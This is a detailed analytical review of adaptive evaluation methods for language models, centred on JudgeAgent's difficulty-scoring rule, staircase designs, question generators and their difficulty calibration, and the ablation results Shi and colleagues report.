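Suppose that, within one batch, JudgeAgent asked hundreds of new questions instead of three. The seeds would soon have little effect on the running score, which would depend mostly on how often the target succeeds at each level.

At the medium level, a model with accuracy m earns an average of 1.5 × m points per question. If m is above 2/3, this average is more than 1, so the running score eventually rises past 1 and the questions become hard. At the hard level, a model with accuracy h earns an average of 2 × h points per question. If h is below 1/2, this average is less than 1, so the score falls back and the questions become medium again. A model that meets both conditions moves back and forth between the two levels, and its score settles near 1 whatever its accuracies are.

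What does vary is the mix of questions. For the average to be 1, the share of hard questions must be

share hard = (1.5 × m - 1) / (1.5 × m - 2 × h)

Two invented models show how much the score can hide.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on medium questions | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy on hard questions | 40% | 10% |
| Long-run score | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of questions that are hard | 64% | 6% |
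| Share of all answers that are correct | 58% | 66% |

The stronger model is better at both difficulty levels, but the two models have the same score. The weaker model has a higher percentage of correct answers because nearly all its questions are medium. Only the share of hard questions ranks the stronger model above the weaker one.

The same thing happens at the lower threshold. A model that gets more than half of the easy questions right and less than a third of the medium ones settles at a score of 0.5. Between these cases, the score does vary with accuracy:

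| Accuracy of the model | Long-run score | New questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy below 1/2 | Its accuracy on easy questions | Easy |
| Easy above 1/2, medium below 1/3 | 0.5 | Easy and medium |
| Medium between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1.5 × its accuracy on medium questions | Medium |
| Medium above 2/3, hard below 1/2 | 1.0 | Medium and hard |
| Hard above 1/2 | 2 × its accuracy on hard questions | Hard |

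To see how much of the ability scale the two flat stretches cover, take a Rasch model with easy, medium and hard questions at difficulties -2, 0 and 2. Every target with an ability between about 0.7 and 2 ends with a score of 1, and every target between -2 and about -0.7 ends with 0.5. Of the four units of ability from -2 to 2, about 2.6 produce only these two scores. The share of hard questions continues to rise with ability, from 17% at an ability of 1 to 48% at 1.5. (A score that took account of each question's difficulty would also separate these models.)

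Some models could settle at either of two difficulty levels. Suppose the levels differ so little in practice that a target gets 60% right at every level. It earns 0.9 points per question at the medium level and 1.2 at the hard level, and either score keeps it at its current level. Luck on the early questions then determines which level it stays at and whether its final score is about 0.9 or 1.2. This could happen if JudgeAgent's "hard" questions were no harder for the target than its "medium" ones.

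JudgeAgent's actual batches are too short for the score to settle, and half of each batch is seeds. If the two invented models both have 80% accuracy on seeds and 95% on easy questions, then over many batches of three seeds and three new questions, the stronger model averages 1.10 and the weaker one 0.92, so the score does separate them. The share of new questions that are hard is 61% for the stronger model and 47% for the weaker one. This share separates them less well than in the long run because it depends so heavily on the seeds. In either case, the clearest thing to report would be the accuracy at each level and the number of questions asked there.

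### Staircases

An up-and-down design, or staircase, chooses the next difficulty level from the last response, without computing an average. Researchers have long used it to measure hearing and eyesight. In a hearing test, the examiner makes the sound fainter after a correct response and louder after a wrong one. Several groups developed the method independently in the 1940s, some to find the weakest sound a person can hear and others to find how hard a blow it takes to set off an explosive. Weiss's computer-run version of Binet's test applied the same rule to questions.

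A staircase needs fewer trials than mapping the whole curve of success against difficulty, because it only has to find the threshold, the level where the person succeeds at some chosen rate. Mapping the curve may take over 100 trials at each of at least five levels, according to *Psychophysical measurements in children*, a paper on testing young listeners. Once a staircase reaches the threshold, it moves back and forth around it, and testers often average the levels at which it changed direction (its reversals) to estimate the threshold.

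The simplest staircase settles where the chance of a correct response is 50%, because steps up and down are then equally likely. Testers can change the rule to target a different rate. *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, a paper about software for hearing tests, describes a version by Levitt in which the test gets harder after two correct responses in a row and easier after any wrong one. If p is the chance of a correct response, the chance of two in a row is p². The staircase settles where p² = 1/2, which makes p about 71%. Requiring three correct responses in a row would raise this to about 79%, and requiring seven would raise it to about 91%.

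Kaernbach's version gets the same effect by using steps of different sizes, as *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* explains. The staircase settles where the chance of a right answer times the step towards harder questions equals the chance of a wrong answer times the step towards easier ones. To settle at 75% correct, the step after a wrong answer must be three times as large as the step after a right one. For 90%, it must be nine times as large.

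This lets a tester choose what "reliably" means in the definition of a knowledge boundary. For example, they can build a staircase to find the level at which a model is right nine times in ten, provided there are enough levels for steps of different sizes. JudgeAgent's rule moves a model up from medium if its accuracy there is above two thirds and down from hard if its accuracy there is below a half, so it has no single target rate.

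A simple staircase chooses the next level using only the current level and the latest answer, while JudgeAgent gives equal weight to every answer since the start of the batch. If a model has a running score of 0.75 after 40 questions, it would have to answer another 21 medium questions correctly in a row before JudgeAgent asked a hard one. A staircase at the medium level would ask a hard question after one correct answer.

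Reacting quickly is useful if the target's success rate changes during the test, for example because the questions move from a subject it knows well to one it doesn't. If the rate stays the same, an answer from the start of the test is as informative as the latest one, and a rule that changes the level after every answer will often change it in the wrong direction by chance. A simple staircase is also rather crude with only three levels. The two invented models above would get hard questions 58% and 37% of the time, which are much closer together than the long-run 64% and 6% under JudgeAgent's rule. However, the staircase would keep collecting answers at all three levels.

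### Staircases for AI models

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Improve MLLM Benchmark Efficiency through Interview*, built a staircase with ten levels for models that handle images as well as text. They had ten models answer every question, then put the questions that all ten got right in level 1, those that nine got right in level 2, and so on up to level 10, for questions that only one got right. They left out questions that no model got right.

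One adaptive test starts at the middle difficulty level and moves up one level after a correct answer or down one after a wrong answer, but only if the answer is informative enough. The less expected an answer is, the more information it carries. At level 3, where 70% of answers are expected to be correct, a correct answer carries about 0.5 bits (before a weighting for confidence) and a wrong one about 1.7 bits. If the cut-off were between those two values, a wrong answer at level 3 would move the model down, but a correct one would never move it up.

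A strong model could therefore get stuck at a low level. Wen and colleagues added a second rule to keep models from staying too long at one level. It overrides the first rule and uses the model's percentage of correct answers at its current level. As printed, the formula moves a model up if that percentage is low and down if it is high. This is presumably a sign error, since the paper elsewhere describes a test that gets harder after success.

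Three months later, several of the same researchers published a simpler version in *A Multi-To-One Interview Paradigm for Efficient MLLM Evaluation* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It starts with three random questions from level 5 and then asks three questions per round. The next round is one level harder if the target gets more than half of the current round right, and one level easier if it gets less than half right. Exactly half is impossible with three questions, so the level normally changes after every round.

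This staircase also settles where the model gets 50% of questions right, because a model with a 50% chance on each question has a 50% chance of getting at least two of three right. Waiting for three answers makes wrong moves less likely, but each move takes three questions. A model that gets 70% of questions right at a level moves up 78% of the time, compared with 70% under a rule that reacts to single answers.

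Shen and colleagues also have three models take turns as interviewer, each with a weight that affects how often it gets a turn. If the target has answered all or none of an interviewer's questions correctly, that interviewer's weight falls by 20%. Otherwise it rises by 20%. This favours interviewers whose questions produce a mixture of right and wrong answers, which is roughly in line with the information formula.

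Under one of Shen and colleagues' rules, the test jumps three levels away if the level switches back and forth between the same two values three times. In a hearing test, a psychologist would take that pattern to mean that the staircase has found the threshold. Shen and colleagues treat it as a sign that the test is stuck, because they want a short test that covers many levels and ranks models in the same order as the full benchmark.

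Both papers use 19 models to compare their short tests with random samples of the same size. They calculate Spearman's rank correlation between each test's ranking of the models and the full benchmark's ranking, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical.

| Benchmark | Questions asked | Random sample | Staircase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEED-Bench (Wen and colleagues) | 50 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
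| SEED-Bench (Wen and colleagues) | 100 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| MMT-Bench (Wen and colleagues) | 10 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| MMT-Bench (Wen and colleagues) | 100 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| ScienceQA (Shen and colleagues) | 30 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| MMT-Bench (Shen and colleagues) | 100 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The staircases do much better than random samples when there are few questions, but their advantage shrinks as the tests get longer. On MMT-Bench, Wen and colleagues found that the random sample was slightly ahead by the time the test reached 100 questions. This is expected when the full benchmark is the standard, because accuracy on a random sample approaches accuracy on the whole benchmark as the sample grows, while accuracy on questions chosen to suit each model need not.

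The comparison also somewhat favors the staircases, because some of the 19 tested models, including GPT-4o and Grok-2, were among the ten whose answers set the difficulty levels in both papers. For those models, the levels already contained some information about their answers to the full benchmark, information that the random samples did not use.

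## How are the new questions written, and do they have the difficulty asked for?

JudgeAgent picks a difficulty level from the running score and collects passages related to the seed questions. It gives the passages to a language model (GPT-4.1 in the 2025 experiments), along with the word "easy", "medium" or "hard", and the model writes a new question. The target answers it, and JudgeAgent awards points as if the question had the requested difficulty.

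### From a seed question to a new one

Before testing starts, JudgeAgent turns the benchmark's reference texts into a network called a context graph. It cuts the texts into chunks, each a paragraph or a few sentences long, and GPT-4.1 lists the entities in each chunk, such as diseases, organs or companies. Each entity becomes a point in the graph, and JudgeAgent links two entities if they occur in the same chunk or document.

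Shi and colleagues describe one medical case in detail. GLM4-Flash had wrongly answered a MedQA question about a closed abdominal injury and peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen. From there, the procedure runs as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 extracts the entities from the seed questions. In this case they included "closed abdominal injury" and "peritonitis".
2. JudgeAgent picks one of these entities at random, finds the most similar entity in the graph, and copies a random chunk that mentions it.
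3. It takes the five most similar neighbours of that entity, leaving out any it has already visited, and moves to one of them at random. Here it reached entities such as "splenic rupture" and "duodenal injury".
4. Among the chunks that mention the new entity, it finds the five most similar to the seed question and adds one of them to the text.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 a preset number of times, then gives the joined passages to GPT-4.1, which writes a question and a reference answer.

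GLM4-Flash gave wrong answers to every new question that involved both duodenal injury and closed abdominal injury. The wording could have caused a single wrong answer to the seed question, but several wrong answers about the same pair of concepts are better evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge.

The walk is a compromise between giving GPT-4.1 only the seed's own reference text and giving it chunks from anywhere in the collection. Shi and colleagues point out that with only the seed's text, GPT-4.1 would write something very close to the seed, while chunks from anywhere could be unrelated to it. They write in the abstract of the July 2026 version that their agents traverse the graph "systematically", but in the 2025 version, at least, each step is a random choice among five candidates, so a second run would produce different questions.

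Every round starts a new walk from the seeds. The target's earlier answers affect the next question only through the difficulty level, because the writing step receives only the seed questions, the graph and that level.

### What the prompt asks for at each level

The prompt casts GPT-4.1 as an interviewer. It must keep the question focused on the chosen entity and supply a correct answer of no more than a word or phrase, which makes grading simple. The levels differ in the kind of thinking they call for:

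- Easy questions test memory. GPT-4.1 should make them by "directly extracting and blanking out content from the given passage".
- Medium questions test comprehension. They should lead the target to "dissect and comprehend concepts involved in the topic".
- Hard questions should make the target "engage in deep thinking and analysis", and GPT-4.1 may not simply blank out part of the passage.

These instructions describe the form of a question but don't specify how often it should be answered correctly. A question with a simple form can still be hard to answer. For example, a blanked-out detail from an obscure text takes no reasoning to fill in but may be impossible to recall.

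Shi and colleagues describe no step that measures the difficulty of the questions they get. Their contamination experiment does give some indirect evidence, because it includes the accuracy of three small models on seed questions and on the first new question of each batch. These are the figures before the models had any training on the benchmark:

| Model | MedQA seeds | MedQA first new question | MultiHop-RAG seeds | MultiHop-RAG first new question |
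| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | 62.17% | 69.94% | 48.77% | 28.30% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.91% | 59.40% | 59.51% | 37.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.93% | 78.04% | 46.31% | 20.59% |

On the medical exam, the new questions were about as hard as the seeds. On the news questions, they were much harder, and the scoring rule can't explain that. If JudgeAgent forms batches at random and applies its usual rule, Qwen2.5-7B, which got 46% of its seeds right, should start about 56% of its batches at the easy level. But it got only 20.59% of the first new questions right, so even if it missed every medium and hard question, it got at most about 37% of the easy ones right.

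This is probably because the target has to recall a detail from a particular news story of late 2023 without seeing the story. Such a question is easy for someone who can see the article, as GPT-4.1 can when it writes the question.

A fair check of difficulty would have GPT-4.1 write questions at all three levels from the same passages and put every question to the same models. Comparing accuracy by requested level in normal runs would be misleading, because the level depends heavily on the seeds. The easy questions in those runs are mostly about the target's weak subjects, which makes them look harder than they are.

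### When the reference answer is wrong

GPT-4.1 also writes the answer key, and JudgeAgent grades the target's answers against it. If the key is wrong, a correct answer gets no points.

A wrong answer key can have a large effect on a short batch. For example, a target might get two of three unlabelled seeds right and be able to answer every new question correctly. If the keys are correct, it gets one medium and two hard questions and finishes with a score of 8.5/6, or 1.42. If the key to the first new question is wrong, the running score falls to 0.75 instead of rising to 1.125. Two more correct answers raise it only to 1.0, so the target is never given a hard question.

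In a long run, wrong keys shift the thresholds. If a tenth of the keys are wrong and the target almost never matches a wrong one, its measured accuracy is 90% of its real accuracy. The target needs a measured accuracy above two thirds to rise from medium to hard, so its real accuracy must be above 74%. If more than a third of the medium keys were wrong, even a model that knew everything would stay at the medium level.

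Wrong answer keys are probably more common on hard questions, because those answers depend on GPT-4.1's reasoning about passages that may come from different articles, whereas the answer to an easy question appears in the passage. If so, the errors would mainly affect the strongest targets, which get most of the hard questions.

Wrong answer keys may also favour some targets over others, because a model that makes the same mistake as GPT-4.1 gets credit for it. GPT-4.1 was one of Shi and colleagues' targets, so it answered questions whose keys it had written, although it didn't have the passages when answering. Grading adds some uncertainty too, because a language model that grades answers may not follow a key that conflicts with the answer it would give itself.

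A second model could catch many of these errors by answering each new question from the same passages. If its answer didn't match the answer key, JudgeAgent could drop the question before giving it to the target model.

### Writing a question that only one of two models can answer

*ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a language model can write questions of a given difficulty. An asker model must write a mathematics question that exactly one of two other models can solve, so the question can be neither trivial nor impossible.

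The asker gets four practice rounds. In each, it gives both solvers a question and sees their answers with a short summary of how they reached them. After these rounds, it writes its final question. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solves that question three times, and if all three answers agree, that answer is used as the answer key.

In one session, the asker was Gemini 3.1 Pro and the solvers were a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 27 billion. Both solvers found the last two digits of 2023^2023 and the tenth term of a number sequence. The third practice question was how many eight-letter strings of A, B and C never contain "AB". Qwen3.5 correctly answered 2,584, but Ministral answered 1,393. Both solved the fourth, about dice. For the final question, the asker returned to the type of problem Ministral had missed, this time with six-letter strings of A, B, C and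 D. Qwen3.5 correctly answered 2,911 and Ministral answered 2,397, so the session counted as a success.

Pratt and colleagues used 20 solvers, ranging from a model with 1.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini Flash models. These solvers form 190 pairs, and each asker had ten sessions with every pair, for a total of 1,900 sessions per asker.

| Asker | Sessions in which exactly one solver was right |
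| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when one solver was small and the other large. Its questions tended to be too easy when both solvers were strong and too hard when both were weak, so it adjusted the difficulty in the right direction but not far enough. The less successful askers wrote more questions that were too easy.

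Pratt and colleagues also checked whether askers adjusted the difficulty at all. They gave the questions written for one weak pair and one strong pair to a small model that was in neither pair. When the best askers had written the questions, the small model failed noticeably more of those for the strong pair than those for the weak pair, but there was little or no difference for less capable askers. An evaluator built on a weak model could therefore follow every step of an adaptive test and still ask questions of roughly constant difficulty.

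The results don't seem to depend on the answer key. When Pratt and colleagues regraded all the sessions with Claude Opus 5, no asker's rate moved by more than 0.6 percentage points. The successes also aren't mostly luck, since the weaker solver was the one that got the answer right in only 75 of 853 successful sessions with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Training can also improve this skill. Pratt and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B by rewarding it for questions that separated two solvers. None of the solvers was better at mathematics than the model itself. The model's success rate rose over 200 training steps in all three runs. Its average accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose from 54.2% to 57.2%, a small gain on a test of only 30 competition problems.

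### How well could a perfect asker do?

Better questions could not close the whole gap between 44.9% and 100%, though Pratt and colleagues treat all of it as room for improvement. Solvers' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so even an ideal question will sometimes get two right answers or two wrong ones.

Suppose the solvers have chances a and b of answering a question correctly, independently of each other. The chance that exactly one succeeds is

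a(1 - b) + b(1 - a)

If the solvers are equally able, b equals a and the success rate becomes 2a(1 - a), which can't exceed 1/2. If their abilities differ, then under the Rasch model the best question has a difficulty halfway between them. The weaker solver's chance of answering it correctly is 1 - a, so the success rate is a² + (1 - a)².

| Gap in ability between the solvers | Stronger solver's chance on the best question | Highest possible success rate |
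| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 53% |
| 2 | 73% | 61% |
| 4 | 88% | 79% |
| 6 | 95% | 91% |

If the 20 solvers were evenly spaced over 6 units of ability, a perfect asker would average about 63% across the 190 pairs. The true limit could be higher, because two models of similar overall ability may differ a lot on one topic, as Ministral and Qwen3.5 did on forbidden strings. But an asker with only four practice questions would need some luck to find such a topic.

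If exactly half of the 20 solvers answer a question correctly, it separates 10 × 10 = 100 of the 190 pairs, or 53%. An asker that could reliably write such questions would beat Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44.9% without practice rounds or any knowledge of the pair.

The questions Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote without practice rounds were generally too easy. Pratt and colleagues had it write 50 and graded each one against all the pairs of solvers. Only 16.3% of the outcomes were successes, where exactly one solver was right, and in 81.7% both were right. The solvers therefore answered about 90% of the questions correctly (81.7% plus half of 16.3%). The model either overestimated the difficulty of its questions or underestimated the solvers.

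JudgeAgent's task is easier in one way, since it needs only three broad levels of difficulty and doesn't have to hit a narrow gap between two models. But its question writer works much like Gemini 3.1 Pro without the practice rounds. JudgeAgent could easily change this by including the target's answers to the seeds, which it already has, in the prompt. It is unclear how far the results carry over from mathematics to factual recall, because a model can often estimate how many steps a calculation takes but has no similar way to estimate how widely known a fact is.

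### Predicting difficulty from the text

An evaluator would not need practice rounds if it could tell from a question's text how hard it is. One approach relies on features that make exam questions hard for people. Chen and Shiu (2025), in *KAQG*, describe a system that writes multiple-choice questions for professional training in Taiwan. It rates each question from 1 to 3 on seven features:

- the length of the question
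- the density of technical terms
- the level of thinking required
- the average length of the answer options
- the similarity of the options to each other
- the similarity of the options to the question
- the number of plausible wrong options

Chen and Shiu report that the resulting questions match expert benchmarks for difficulty. But several of these features work by making a question tiring or confusing to read, and there is little reason to expect a language model to struggle with long questions or technical vocabulary as a trainee would.

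The other approach is to learn from real answers. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected 172 language models' answers to 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, including MedQA and MMLU. They used Llama-3-8B to turn each question, with a short description of its dataset, into a list of 4,096 numbers. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts a question's Rasch difficulty from those numbers.

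Truong and colleagues tested the formula by comparing two versions of the Rasch model, one with difficulties calibrated from answers in the usual way and one with difficulties predicted from the question text. The two versions were about equally good at predicting which questions a language model would get right across the datasets, including questions left out of the fitting. So a question's text contains a good deal of information about how hard it is for language models, and a simple formula trained on enough real answers can extract it.

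Truong and colleagues' formula learned from thousands of examples of what models get wrong, which is different from asking a language model for its opinion. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50 questions were much too easy, even though it is far more capable than Llama-3-8B. The formula's examples came from models released up to 2024, and it would need new ones to stay accurate for the models of 2026.

The QuALITY difficulty labels, which are based on people's answers, can also indicate difficulty for models. Qwen3 got 94.63% of the easy questions right, 88.53% of the medium ones and 80.10% of the hard ones. The labels therefore put the questions in the right order for Qwen3, but even the hard ones are fairly easy for it. If we ignore guessing, the easy and hard questions are about 1.5 units apart for Qwen3 on the Rasch scale.

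### A generator trained to hit a number

Truong and colleagues went on to train a question writer that takes a target difficulty as a number. They started with Llama-3.1-8B and proceeded in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned the model on the existing questions, each paired with the difficulty that their formula predicted for it.
2. They trained it further by reinforcement learning, where the penalty was the distance between the requested difficulty and the predicted difficulty of the question it wrote.
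3. When they used the generator, they had it write 64 candidates for each request and kept the one with the closest predicted difficulty.

The average error was 0.12 units on the requests used in training and 0.15 on new ones, nearly ten times smaller than after fine-tuning alone. An error of 0.15 would hardly matter in practice, because a model with a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of the requested difficulty would have a chance between 46% and 54% on the question it got.

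However, 0.15 is the distance between the requested and predicted difficulty, and no model had answered these questions. The real error also includes the formula's error. If the formula is typically off by 1 unit on new questions, the real error is also about 1 unit, and writing 64 candidates instead of one does not reduce the formula's error.

Training against the formula may even make its mistakes larger, because the generator is rewarded whenever the formula predicts the requested difficulty, even if the prediction is wrong. Some of the samples that Truong and colleagues print are odd enough to raise this worry. One request for tips on starting a fire in a shed repeats itself many times, and they mention that their generators had trouble stopping at the right point.

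They later gave real models questions generated for AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark where a model passes by refusing a harmful request. They generated 1,000 questions with a model based on Llama and another 1,000 with one based on Mistral. Thirty-five models answered these and the original questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers. For the 27 models used in calibration, ability estimates from the original questions correlated at 0.96 with estimates from the original and generated questions together. For the other eight, estimates from the original questions correlated at about 0.81 with those from either generated set.

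The correlation of 0.96 is high partly because the original questions contribute to both estimates. The 0.81 is a fairer test, but with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96. More importantly, both figures measure whether the generated questions rank models in the same way as the originals, which they could do even if every question were two units harder than requested. Comparing the requested difficulties with those measured from the 27 models' answers would show whether the questions are as difficult as requested, but Truong and colleagues report only the correlations between abilities.

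### Measuring difficulty from repeated answers

Instead of predicting difficulty, an evaluator can also ask a model the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. *RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this to train models that answer questions about images. One copy of the model writes a question and another answers it ten times. If c is the fraction of answers that match the most common one, the question's difficulty score is the smaller of c and 1 - c.

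When all ten answers agree, c is 1 and the score is 0. When five agree, the score reaches its maximum of 0.5. When only two agree, it falls to 0.2, since answers that scattered usually mean the solver can't work out the answer or the question is defective. The questioner earns more reward for a higher score, so it learns to write questions near the limit of what the solver can do.

This method needs no answer key, so it avoids the problem of wrong keys. But it judges difficulty by how often a solver's answers agree, so a question looks easy if the solver gives the same wrong answer ten times. This is a serious flaw in a test of knowledge, because errors that a model makes consistently are among the things an evaluator most wants to find.

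A vague question can also get a high difficulty score. Without further controls, Xu and colleagues' questioner drifted towards asking for estimates of quantities that nobody could work out from the picture. The solver's guesses varied, so these questions were scored as difficult. Late in training, the share of questions that were valid and had a correct majority answer fell below 10%. JudgeAgent's question writer isn't trained on the results, so its questions shouldn't decay in this way. Training it with rewards for questions that split the target's answers would create the same risk.

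To filter out bad questions, Xu and colleagues had the solver judge whether each question made sense and whether the majority answer was correct. Measured against a stronger model's verdicts, this check caught about 90% of the bad questions, and about 70% of the questions it rejected were bad. If 300 of 1,000 generated questions were bad, the check would reject about 386, of which 270 would be bad and 116 good. About 30 of the remaining 614 would be bad, so the share of bad questions would fall from 30% to about 5%.

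Losing 116 good questions would do little harm to a test if they were a random selection, but they may be disproportionately hard. A model that checks questions is more likely to reject one it can't solve itself, and an evaluator needs hard questions to test a strong model.

Repeated answers from the target model show how hard a question is for that model, which is what the test is meant to measure. The evaluator needs answers from other models to check whether a "hard" question deserves 2 points. Under the Rasch model, if n models of known ability each answer a question whose difficulty matches their ability, the standard error of its difficulty is about 2/√n. Ten models give an error of 0.63 units and 100 models give 0.2. Placing each question precisely would take a large panel, and running that panel on every new question would cancel much of the saving from a short adaptive test.

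Checking the three levels as a whole takes much less work. GPT-4.1 could write 100 questions at each level from the same 100 sets of passages, and ten models could answer them all. Those 3,000 short answers would be enough to tell whether success rates fall from easy to medium to hard, and to estimate by how much to within a few percentage points.

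## Does adapting the difficulty improve the evaluation?

Shi and colleagues tested the adaptive rule by switching it off. On a medical exam, JudgeAgent's advice was clearly less useful to one target model without the rule, and very slightly less useful to two others. These results and those below come from the 2025 version of their paper. They measure how much the advice helps a target on a second try, which is only loosely related to how well JudgeAgent locates the target's knowledge boundary.

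### Judging an evaluation by its advice

Nobody has a complete record of what a model like GPT-4.1 knows, so Shi and colleagues had nothing to compare JudgeAgent's findings with directly. They used an indirect test instead. If an evaluation finds a model's real weaknesses, then advice about those weaknesses should help the model do better. The procedure for each batch is:

1. JudgeAgent asks three seed questions and three new ones, as usual.
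2. GPT-4.1 receives all six questions with the correct answers and the target's answers. It describes the target's gaps in knowledge and reasoning and writes suggestions.
3. The target answers the seed questions again with the suggestions in its prompt.

The gain in accuracy is the share of questions that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. For GLM4-Flash on MedQA, these shares were 13.46% and 0.73%, so the gain was 12.73 percentage points.

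Shi and colleagues tested four target models (GLM4-Flash, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on three benchmarks. For MedQA and MultiHop-RAG, they withheld the reference texts, so the targets had to answer from memory. For QuALITY, they supplied the passage with each question because the questions depend on the passages, many of which are fiction.

The advice helped every target on QuALITY, though by less than on the medical exam:

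| Target | QuALITY before advice | QuALITY after advice | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM4-Flash | 73.48% | 76.38% | 2.90 |
| Qwen3 | 87.83% | 88.84% | 1.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.13% | 92.75% | 3.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.77% | 96.38% | 2.61 |

These percentages all match whole numbers of answers out of 690, about a third of the 2,086 QuALITY questions the paper lists. If the total was 690, Qwen3 corrected 13 answers and spoiled 6. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in six if the advice had no effect, so it may not have helped Qwen3. The results for the other three models are much more lopsided. GPT-4.1, for example, corrected 27 answers and spoiled 2.

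The paper appears to swap "easy" and "hard" when it describes its QuALITY labels. This would matter only if JudgeAgent had also used the swapped labels for scoring, in which case the easiest seeds would have earned 2 points and the hardest 1 point.

### Switching off the adaptive rule

Shi and colleagues removed parts of JudgeAgent one at a time on MedQA to see which ones matter. They kept the target's first answers to the seeds, so every version started from the same accuracy. One version wrote its new questions under fixed difficulty instructions. Another drew passages at random from the whole collection instead of following the context graph. A third asked no new questions, so GPT-4.1 wrote its advice from only the seeds and the target's answers to them.

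| Target | Accuracy before advice | Gain, full JudgeAgent | Gain, fixed difficulty | Gain, random passages | Gain, no new questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM4-Flash | 80.09% | 12.73 | 9.59 | 8.50 | 6.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.97% | 7.47 | 6.98 | 6.39 | 4.85 |
| Qwen3 | 91.71% | 4.67 | 4.23 | 3.86 | 1.30 |

Fixing the difficulty lowered the result by 3.14 points for GLM4-Flash, 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.44 for Qwen3, or about 40, 6 and 6 of the 1,273 questions. Removing the new questions lowered it by about 80, 33 and 43 questions. For the two stronger targets, most of the benefit therefore came from asking new questions, and the choice of difficulty added little. Using random passages lowered the result more than fixing the difficulty did for all three targets, which suggests that a question's subject matters more than its difficulty.

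The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars for this experiment, but we can estimate how much the results could vary by chance. GPT-4.1 initially missed about 191 questions and corrected roughly half of them with either version of JudgeAgent. If each correction were an independent coin toss, the difference between two equally good versions would have a standard error of about 10 questions. The observed difference was 6. For Qwen3, the difference was also 6, with a standard error of about 8. For GLM4-Flash, the difference was 40, with a standard error of about 12.

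These rough standard errors are too large if both versions tend to correct the same questions, and too small if chance affects whole batches at once, which is likely because three seeds share one set of suggestions. Still, the adaptive rule probably helped GLM4-Flash, while the results for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 are consistent with no effect. All three differences have the same sign, but that would happen one time in four if the rule had no effect.

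The count of 1,273 questions may be wrong. No whole number of correct answers out of 1,273 gives 80.09%, since 1,019 gives 80.05% and 1,020 gives 80.13%. But 2,744 out of 3,426 gives 80.09%, and MedQA's test set from mainland China has 3,426 questions. The starting accuracies of GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 are also possible with 3,426 questions but not with 1,273. If the experiment used that test set, the differences are about 108, 17 and 15 questions, with standard errors of about 20, 17 and 13. GLM4-Flash's difference is then even less likely to be due to chance, but the other two could still easily be.

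Shi and colleagues conclude that JudgeAgent's components are particularly helpful to weaker models. This is partly because weaker models have more mistakes to correct. GLM4-Flash, the weakest target, initially made more than twice as many as Qwen3, the strongest. Adapting the difficulty raised the share of initial mistakes that each target corrected from 56% to 68% for GLM4-Flash, from 55% to 61% for Qwen3 and from 49% to 51% for GPT-4.1. By this measure, GLM4-Flash still benefited most, but Qwen3 benefited more than GPT-4.1.

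The level used in the fixed version could also explain the pattern, but the paper doesn't specify it. If it was "hard", fixing the level would change little for Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, which by the earlier calculation already start about 77% and 61% of their MedQA batches at that level. GLM4-Flash starts only about half of its batches there, so it would lose more. A fuller experiment would include a fixed version at each of the three levels. It would also include a version that assigns levels at random in the same proportions as the adaptive one, because a mixture of levels might produce better advice even without matching them to the target.

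### Could the advice give the answers away?

GPT-4.1 can see the correct answers when it writes its advice. Its instructions are to give guidance "ensuring the LLM can answer correctly for the same questions". An obvious hint at the right option would satisfy those instructions and raise the target's accuracy, even if JudgeAgent's evaluation had revealed nothing about the target's knowledge.

Qwen3's results illustrate the problem. On their own, GPT-4.1 scores 84.97% on MedQA and Qwen3 scores 91.71%, yet Qwen3 scores 96.38% with GPT-4.1's advice. A weaker model can help a stronger one in this way if it has the answer key and the textbook.

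Even a small hint could produce a sizeable gain. Suppose every question has four options and the advice reveals only that the target's earlier choice was wrong. A target that then guesses among the other three would correct a third of its mistakes. The gain would be 6.6 points for GLM4-Flash, 5.0 for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for Qwen3. The actual gains from advice based on the seeds alone were 6.41, 4.85 and 1.30 points.

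The advice evidently doesn't consistently state the answers outright, because on its second try GPT-4.1 still missed about half of the questions it had originally got wrong. This objection also applies less to the comparison between versions of JudgeAgent than to the gains themselves. Every version had the answers to the seed questions, so that access can't by itself explain why new questions improved the advice.

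But new questions also add information, because GPT-4.1 bases them on the reference texts. Its advice can therefore include relevant facts from those texts regardless of how the target answered.

In the abdominal injury case, GLM4-Flash missed that peritonitis can appear late after an injury to either the colon or the duodenal bulb (the first part of the small intestine). When GPT-4.1 was given only GLM4-Flash's answer to the seed question, it listed general consequences of closed abdominal injury, and GLM4-Flash got the question wrong again. After the new questions about duodenal injury, GPT-4.1 gave more specific advice and GLM4-Flash answered correctly. JudgeAgent's questions may have revealed what GLM4-Flash didn't know, or the passages may simply have supplied the missing fact.

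One could distinguish between these explanations by giving GPT-4.1 the new questions and their answers but hiding the target's responses. If the advice worked just as well, the interview would have provided only reference material, with no diagnosis of the target.

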